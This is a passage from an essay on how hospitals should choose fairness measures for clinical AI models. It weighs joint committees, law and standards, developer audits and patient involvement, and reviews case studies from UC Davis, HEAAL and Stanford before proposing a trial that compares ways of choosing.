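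The measures described earlier make this dispute more precise. Suppose that among patients who turn up, 20% of the poorer ones and 5% of the richer ones find their slot double-booked. The clinicians are in effect asking for equal false positive rates, so that poorer and richer patients who keep their appointments face the same risk of a double-booked slot. The executives are defending a single threshold. A statistician could tell both sides how many more slots would go empty under the clinicians' rule.

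Banja and colleagues propose compromises that avoid the choice. The clinic could double-book only short visits, or only at quiet times of day. In a third case, staff use a model's predictions of death to press families to stop treatment, which some of their coworkers think discriminates against poorer patients. Banja and colleagues propose using the same predictions to refer patients to palliative care specialists instead. These compromises change how the predictions are used, and a developer working alone would be unlikely to think of them. This is a better argument for joint work than the hope that it will produce agreement on a measure.

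It does not help when every option harms someone. Banja and colleagues say the most worrying gap in their proposal is that it offers no way to settle disputes within a team. A hospital could at least agree beforehand on who decides if the team cannot, and publish the minority's reasons with the decision. The cases also show that the dispute is often with management, which is missing from the usual list of ethicists, clinicians and quantitative scientists.

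### A common standard

Local groups may never agree on a measure, so a legislature or professional body could choose one for everyone. A common standard would let hospitals compare products and stop developers from picking a measure after seeing the results. It would also protect patients at small hospitals that employ no ethicist or statistician. Unlike a hospital committee, a legislature has democratic authority over contested values.

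Existing standards do not go that far. Three sets of guidelines are prominent in medical AI:

- TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for prediction models, tells researchers to describe and justify what they did about fairness and to report performance for key groups.
- FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline, tells developers to look for sources of bias early, record relevant characteristics of patients, and test for and correct bias.
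- STANDING Together covers datasets. Those who compile them should document which patients they include and leave out, and those who use them should check performance in the groups at risk.

None of the three prescribes a measure, and none is law. Matos and colleagues say that they treat fairness with "minimal specificity".

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans federally funded hospitals and insurers from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. These include triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use the protected characteristics as inputs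 and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

The rule does not specify how to measure discrimination or how large a gap is acceptable. The cost-prediction program harmed Black patients without using race, so checking its inputs for race would not have revealed the problem. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many tools also fall outside the rule's definition. The model that predicts missed appointments may be one of them.

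The rule's reach became less certain in 2026. After a federal court struck out the provisions on gender identity, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), which enforces the rule, announced that the core protections remained in effect. In July, however, HHS ended liability for disparate impact, meaning unintended harm to a group, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Statistical disparities can now serve only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that this change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 defines its ban on racial discrimination by reference to Title VI, so lawyers can dispute how far it still covers unintended harm.

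The same change removed a provision that allowed funded organisations to give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving inadequately. An American hospital that wanted to give Black patients priority would therefore need both legal and ethical advice. Paulus and Kent had already called for combining statistical and legal thinking. If three professions chose jointly without a lawyer, they could produce a policy that the hospital is not allowed to adopt.

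The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need outside certification, and software for emergency triage, as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to address them. Where appropriate, their instructions must also state how the system performs for specific groups. The Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use or which gaps between groups to tolerate. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

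More specific law would carry its own risk. Some American fairness checks borrow the four-fifths rule from employment, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. In the care-management example, white patients' rate is only 69% of Black patients' rate, so the programme would count as unfair to white patients under this rule. Matos and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule does not capture American disparate-impact law. They consider conditional statistical parity a better match for European non-discrimination law, but a regulator that required it would still have to say which differences between patients are legitimate for every kind of care.

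Standards from professional bodies raise a similar difficulty, because the same lung function equation can help patients in a clinic but harm job applicants.

Law is better suited to setting minimum requirements. It can require a hospital to name its fairness measure before seeing the results, publish its reasons, and report performance by group. It can also set a minimum for some uses. Current standards mostly tell hospitals and developers to deal with unfairness without defining it, so someone still has to choose the measure.

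### Developers under audit

Developers are the obvious candidates because they know the data and only they can change the label or the training. A company that sells a model to 500 hospitals can examine it thoroughly once, while 500 hospital committees would repeat the work with less information. Technology companies and universities already provide free software for testing fairness, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the University of Chicago's Aequitas. If independent auditors checked the results, the public would not have to rely on the company's good intentions.

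The evidence on how developers behave is limited but discouraging. Banja and colleagues cite a report that developers sometimes run fairness tools only as a final formality before release. They also cite interviews in which a data scientist said that colleagues did not wonder whether their work was ethical, and others described how money and fame could affect people's judgement. A few interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. But companies would face commercial pressure whatever their developers' attitudes, because a company gains little by reporting a gap that its competitors do not look for.

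Auditors need access to information, and companies often refuse it, claiming that their models are trade secrets. A 2023 federal rule partly addressed this by requiring developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HHS (2023) said this would let clinical users assess algorithms for fairness, among other things. It also said that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. California's attorney general (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

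Two years later, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements entirely as part of an effort to reduce costs for developers and providers, according to ONC's official summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule of October 2026 kept most of the proposal's aims but was much less sweeping. Auditing by outsiders is a weak safeguard if the information it depends on can lose its legal protection so soon.

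Even an honest and fully audited developer lacks some of the knowledge needed to choose the measure. The developer does not know how many care-management places each hospital has, or whether the hospital's patients can get to appointments. An auditor can confirm that the model meets the chosen measure without asking whether that measure was the right one. A model's performance also changes over time. Matos and colleagues describe a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery in American veterans. Over ten years, its accuracy declined more for Black patients than for white patients.

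A sensible arrangement would be for the developer to report several measures for each group, with their uncertainty, and for the hospital to choose among them. The choice of label is harder to leave to the hospital, because the developer has to make it before any hospital sees the model. Clinicians and ethicists therefore need to be involved at the company too.

### Patients and the public

If the deepest disagreements are about values, the people who live with the results may have the best claim to settle them. A patient can have a view on whether the last bed should go to the sickest person or the one most likely to recover without understanding calibration. Paulus and Kent observe that handing the decision back to human experts would just hide the conflict, whereas formal predictions open it to communal scrutiny. On this view, having three professions choose jointly wastes that opportunity,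 because it keeps the scrutiny among experts.

This argument is strong for principles but weaker for measures. Most people would need a long explanation before they could say whether they preferred equal sensitivity or calibration, and whoever gives the explanation can influence their answer. Banja and colleagues want the public's assessment to be part of every review of a model's impact, but they admit that this would first require a major effort to educate the public, which nobody has yet made. They also ask who would count as representative. A majority could outvote a small group of patients whose poor treatment was the reason for holding the vote.

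The public could set the principles and leave the professions to turn them into measures. A citizens' panel might decide, for example, that a model's sensitivity should not fall below a certain level for any group, or that scarce places should go first to the sickest. Statisticians and clinicians would work out what that meant for a particular model and report back any drawbacks the panel had not expected.

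### Is joint choice workable?

If a hospital had 50 models, and a committee of eight held three two-hour meetings about each, the work would take 2,400 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. Meanwhile, patients might go without a useful alert. The hospital could avoid much of this work and delay by choosing a measure once for each type of use. The three questions would have similar answers for most alerts about emergencies on the ward, so one decision could cover them, and the committee could concentrate on models that ration care or use a doubtful label. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems* (Runquist, 2026) proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. These hospitals could also share a committee.

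A group decision can make it unclear who is to blame. If a model misses more sick women than men, the statistician can say that the doctors chose the threshold, and the doctors can say that the ethicist approved it. This is a reason to have the group recommend the measure and one named executive sign the decision, who must explain any departure from the group's advice. Runquist argues that the leaders who buy and monitor AI have the most direct influence over its effects, and assigns specific decisions to specific leadership roles. American law also supports separating advice from authority, since the Section 1557 duty falls on the hospital regardless of who sat on its committee.

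The suspicion that an ethics committee will exist only for show is harder to dismiss. McLennan, Lee and colleagues argue in *AI ethics is not a panacea* that adopting ethical principles will always fall short unless people also address the disparities behind the data. A committee's approval could even do harm by giving a poor model the false neutrality that McCradden and colleagues describe. Much depends on what the hospital allows the committee to decide. If executives ask it only how to make double-booking fairer, they have already decided to double-book. A committee that could reject a model and see patients' outcomes a year later would not be just for show, though few hospitals may want to give it that power.

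The complaint that the current proposal for joint choice leaves patients out is correct, and the remedy is to include them. Patients have a stake in the result and know things that the professions miss. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, found that 90% of 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI defined groups by demographic characteristics such as sex and race. When they asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford who might be harmed by three predictive tools, the answers covered eleven groups, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. A developer who compared results only by race and sex would not have checked most of these groups.

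Eleven of the 28 were patients, all from the hospital's own partnership programme. People who volunteer for such a programme probably find it easier than most to reach the hospital and talk to its staff. For a care-management model, the most useful members might be patients who have missed appointments. To include them, the hospital would have to go to them, pay them for their time and hold some meetings outside working hours.

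## What joint work has looked like in practice

Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, call for ethicists, medical practitioners and quantitative scientists to assess fairness measures, interventions and trade-offs together. In an adaptive trial, for example, researchers can use early results to give more of the later patients the treatment that seems to be working, so people who join late have better prospects than people who join early. Chien and colleagues think research on fairness has paid too little attention to this trade-off between learning which treatment works and treating the patients in the trial.

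Their analysis draws on medical ethics as well as statistics, but they list no clinical or ethics department among their affiliations, and they did not follow any patients. Their paper is evidence that quantitative scientists can read widely, which is different from making decisions with other professions. Three American projects come closer to joint decision-making.

### A care-management model at UC Davis

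Care managers at UC Davis Health, a California health system with about 160,000 patients, contact people at risk of a medical crisis and coordinate their care. A model helps them choose whom to contact by predicting each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists in population health, health equity and information technology met for two years to develop a procedure for making such models fairer, and applied it to this model. Patients gave their views on some parts of the work.

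Many of the reported changes were to the care around the model. Some patients said they had more pressing things to do than answer the phone, so staff began to call at different times of the month. Staff also received training on how racism and other social disadvantages affect patients' trust, and a standard text for telling patients that a model had selected them. When building the model, the team checked which features were missing more often for some groups. The final version used 31 of 215 candidate features.

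The team had little say over two choices that matter a great deal for fairness. The health system had already chosen the label because it wanted to reduce hospital stays and emergency visits. Staff capacity determined the threshold, a risk score of 60.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the model on the records of 114,311 patients. The table gives their results for unplanned hospital stays in four of the groups. The last row is calculated from the other rows and the published specificities.

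| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an unplanned hospital stay | 4.4% | 8.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Sensitivity | 39.2% | 51.1% | 35.1% | 30.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.1% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |
| Share flagged | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.9% | 5.3% |

Someone who wants equal sensitivity would worry most about the Asian American group. To match its sensitivity for white patients, the model would have had to flag about 50 more of the 546 Asian American patients who went into hospital. Someone who gives priority to disadvantaged patients might be fairly content, because sensitivity was higher for Black patients than for white ones, and higher in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods (46%) than in the healthiest (27%). Someone who wants accurate risks would look at Hispanic patients, whom the model flagged less often than white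 patients even though they went into hospital slightly more often.

The model overestimated everyone's risk because half of the patients in its training data had the outcome, but it did so less for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients. Gupta and colleagues describe this as slightly better calibration in their results section and as lower predicted risk for these groups in the abstract, and the two descriptions are compatible. At the same score, Black and Hispanic patients were more likely than white patients to be hospitalized, so a single threshold puts them at a disadvantage. The difference was modest. At a predicted risk of 50%, Black patients had about 14% higher odds of hospitalization than white patients.

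The team reported several measures but did not choose among them or say how large a gap would be too large. Operations staff kept the threshold at 60. Gupta and colleagues say this reduced potential bias for some groups, but their results table covers only that threshold.

The test also left out 31,470 patients (21.6%) whose records lacked a risk score, gender, race or neighbourhood. Some records lacked a neighbourhood because the hospital had no address for the patient. If these patients included homeless people, the test missed some of the people it was most important to include.

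It is hard to tell what difference the joint work made, because Gupta and colleagues give no results for an earlier version of the model or for a similar hospital that built one without an equity team. In its announcement, UC Davis Health says that AI is helping it predict who may need care and eventually keep them out of hospital, but Gupta and colleagues tested only the predictions and did not measure whether the patients whom staff contacted stayed healthier.

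### A procedure for ten health organisations

The Health AI Partnership is a group of American healthcare organisations and outside partners. Its researchers interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, but could not reach a consensus on how to assess an AI product's effect on health inequities. In February 2023 the partnership brought together 77 people from ten healthcare organisations and four partners to work on that question. According to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, one of the workshop's two goals was to let people talk openly about difficult subjects such as health equity.

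*Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure drafted by a computer scientist, a project manager, a clinician, an expert on law and regulation, a community representative, and a scholar who studies technology in its social setting. HEAAL has 37 steps for assessing an existing product and 34 for a new one, and it lists who should take part in each step. The hospital searches its own records for inequities, sets a goal for reducing them, chooses fairness measures that suit the goal, and writes down its reasons.

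People agreed on a process for deciding even though they could not agree on how to judge fairness. That is useful progress, but each hospital still has to make the difficult choice itself.

Data scientists at Duke Health tried out two drafts on a model that predicts sepsis in children. They found the first draft repetitive and vague about authority, and they asked for instructions to "seek approval from" particular people instead of "engage" them. This request is sensible because a data scientist told only to "engage" a nurse does not know what happens if the nurse objects.

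The drafting also produced the idea that a model could perform unevenly across groups and still do good, which comparing error rates would not have suggested. For example, staff may be too quick to treat the behaviour of patients from a disadvantaged group as an emergency that calls for restraints. A model trained on the staff's records could perform unevenly, but it could still help if the hospital used it to offer all high-risk patients support before a crisis. HEAAL therefore assesses a model's fairness separately from its effect on health equity.

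The group had also planned to cover law and regulation but dropped the subject because no single set of steps suited every product and state, so a hospital that follows HEAAL would still need legal advice.

Kim, Hasan and colleagues report whether the testers found the procedure usable, but not whether it changed the sepsis model or improved any child's care. They developed and tested HEAAL on models that health organisations had built themselves, while most hospitals buy theirs. They also warn that a hospital could use the procedure as a "rubber stamp" by selecting patients or results that make a model look good. As a safeguard, they propose a public register of assessments, like those for clinical trials.

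### What people at Stanford noticed

The Stanford interviews by Mahamadou and colleagues give better evidence on whether people in different roles notice different problems. One of the three tools, LabAlert, alerts doctors when a repeat blood test is likely to show no change. A clinician saw a danger for patients who have recently bled and are restarting anti-clotting drugs. Their blood count may look stable, so the tool could flag another test as unnecessary even though doctors still want to monitor them for several days.

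HeartRead searches electrocardiograms for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers knew that some patterns suggesting this disease in a person of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. The third tool, SendOff, predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A patient worried about people who cannot read the English instructions for their medicines. None of the 73 published studies in Mahamadou and colleagues' review had compared results for patients with limited English.

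These examples support the premise that no single profession has all the knowledge needed to choose well. But what the professions know can overlap, since the developer who raised the point about athletes seems to have been drawing on medical training.

The interviews consulted people without asking them to decide anything together. Clinicians and developers spoke to the researchers one at a time, some of the patients met in groups, and nobody had to weigh one person's concern against another's. The study does not report whether anyone changed the tools as a result. For most of the groups that people named, it also gives no evidence that the tool performed worse. The main exception is SendOff. A developer said its earlier versions had done worse for patients with diabetes, mental illness, frailty, or weak immune systems.

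### Experts who disagree about the problem

The published accounts of these projects contain little about what the participants disagreed on, but interviews with experts fill part of that gap. For *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (2023), Aquino, Carter and colleagues interviewed 72 people, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 7 entrepreneurs and 3 consumer representatives.

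Most of them, mainly clinicians and regulators, considered algorithmic bias a problem. A small group accepted that AI could be biased but thought its benefits mattered more. One entrepreneur said that biased doctors had been hurting people all along, and a screening manager said that an algorithm's biases can at least be measured. Another small group, including developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers, denied that bias was a problem in medicine, or at least in Australia.

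A clinician in this last group argued that a rib fracture looks the same on a scan whatever the patient's race. Aquino and colleagues reply that American patients from racial minorities are more likely to go to hospitals with poorer imaging equipment and less experienced people reading the scans. A model can therefore learn from worse data about these patients even if the fractures themselves are no different.

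Those who wanted something done disagreed about who should do it. Some, mainly developers and data scientists, thought people outside science and technology should obtain representative data. Others, from various professions, thought everyone involved was responsible. Aquino and colleagues defend shared responsibility by drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who holds that people are responsible for what they should have known and for what they ought to be able to control, even if they did not cause the problem. Without some agreement to share responsibility, each member of a hospital's panel could treat data quality as someone else's job.

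The experts also disagreed about whether to record race and other social identities. A few, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave them out of the data to avoid bias. Some clinicians, entrepreneurs, regulators and consumer representatives wanted to include them, partly to find out which people the health system was failing to reach. Many others were unsure; one regulatory expert, who had ten different backgrounds, wondered which to use.

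The researchers recruited through Twitter, newsletters and direct invitations, so the sizes of these groups do not show how common each view is. But the study shows that a panel with one member from each profession might begin by arguing about whether there is anything to fix. A hospital could shorten that argument by giving the panel the hospital's own results for each patient group, which are probably harder to dismiss than studies from elsewhere.

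There is more agreement about when the professions should meet. In *Physicians' and Machine Learning Researchers' Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues put open-ended questions to 10 machine-learning researchers and 11 physicians at American universities in 2020 and 2021. Eighteen of the 21 raised issues about the earliest stage of a project, when a team decides what problem to solve. Participants from both professions described a conflict between computing's emphasis on rapid innovation and medicine's concern for patients. These answers support bringing clinicians in before anyone chooses a label. But all the physicians already had some professional contact with AI, so they may have been more willing than most to spend time on it.

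### What patients and the public say

Patients had a limited role in most of these projects. In *AI in Health Care* (2026), a KFF podcast episode, the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities AI tools are meant to serve should help shape how those tools are governed, alongside regulators and review boards. Surveys suggest that involving these communities could change some decisions.

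Adibi, Sadatsafavi and several colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, using quotas to include about equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. While 75.3% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in a clinical calculator, 47.1% were comfortable with postal code. Only 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity in clinical decisions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also cite a nationally representative survey of 1,750 American adults, in which 79.8% wanted their physician to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out.

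Professionals replaced race with neighbourhood deprivation in the American Heart Association's equations for heart risk. If they expected patients to find a measure of deprivation more acceptable than race, the result for postal codes suggests they may have been wrong.

Professionals and the public also differ on which lung function equations to use. In the 43-country survey, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged one. Adibi and Sadatsafavi contrast this with a survey of 66 American lung specialists, of whom 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% preferred race-averaged ones. The sample of specialists is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 40%.

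The specialists may still be right. The public is less likely to know that a race-specific equation can make damaged lungs look normal, and may have assumed that more information is better. But the specialists may agree with one another partly because their professional societies recommend the race-averaged equation. The two surveys also covered different countries, so part of the gap may not be due to expertise.

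Still, the gap matters because a panel made up only of professionals could easily include nobody who holds a view common among the public. If a hospital picked three specialists at random from people like those surveyed, there would be a 75% chance that none of them preferred the race-specific equations. For three members of the public, the chance would be 22%. The professionals might still reach the better decision, but nobody on the panel would have made them answer the case for those equations.

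Patients might also change the question from whether an algorithm should include race to whether its racial categories fit the hospital's patients. Professionals could spend a whole meeting on the first question without discussing the second. In the 43-country survey, between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the algorithm, did not see themselves in the racial categories the algorithm offered.

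An explanation seems to help. In the survey, 87.9% of respondents said they would be comfortable if a doctor explained why an algorithm used race. A real explanation may persuade fewer people, because it is easy to agree to an imaginary one. A hospital could test this cheaply by adding its reasons to a notice like the one at UC Davis and asking patients what they thought.

### A trial of joint choice

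None of these efforts compared joint choice with another way of choosing or measured patients' health afterwards. The UC Davis project shows that joint work can change how staff reach patients, and the Stanford interviews show that it can lengthen the list of groups to check. Neither shows that a panel would choose a better model than a well-advised data scientist.

A trial could compare three arrangements:

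- A data scientist decides alone.
- A data scientist consults clinicians, an ethicist and patients, and then decides.
- A data scientist, clinicians, an ethicist and patients decide together.

The most important comparison is between consulting and deciding together, because if consulting works as well, hospitals need good advice more than they need committees. The data scientist who consults should get as many hours of the others' time as a panel uses. Otherwise a panel might do better only because more work went into its decision.

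The researchers could begin by giving everyone the same old records from one care-management programme. Everyone would choose a label, a fairness measure, a threshold and a plan for follow-up, and the researchers would then work out which patients each choice would have selected and how ill those patients were. If 60% of data scientists working alone would keep cost as the label, compared with 30% of panels, about 42 lone data scientists and 42 panels would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six people on each panel, this comparison would need fewer than 300 participants.

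Panel members should also write down their own choices before they meet. The researchers could then see whether discussion changed people's minds or the panel just followed its most senior member. If the panels and the data scientists made much the same choices, there would be little reason to go further.

If their choices differed, the next step would be to assign hospitals at random to consultation or joint choice and follow their patients for a year. The main outcome should be patients' health, reported for each group and for everyone together, because people with different views of fairness all care about it. A trial that scored hospitals on a fairness measure such as equal sensitivity would favour whichever side had aimed for it. Patients who have trouble getting to a hospital can look healthy in its records, so the researchers should count deaths as well as hospital stays, and take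 blood tests from a random sample of patients, including some whom the model did not select.

This part would be expensive. Suppose that 30% of seriously ill patients in the worst-served group have an unplanned hospital stay within a year, and that joint choice would reduce this to 25%. If patients' outcomes were independent, the trial would need about 1,250 patients on each side. But patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If 2% of the variation lay between hospitals and each hospital contributed 100 patients, the trial would need 38 hospitals on each side, or 76 in total. For comparison, the Health AI Partnership's workshop brought together ten organisations.

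Even that estimate is optimistic, because a different model mainly changes which patients get a care manager, and a care manager can prevent only some hospital stays. Detecting an improvement half as large would take about 300 hospitals, so the experiment on old records should come first.
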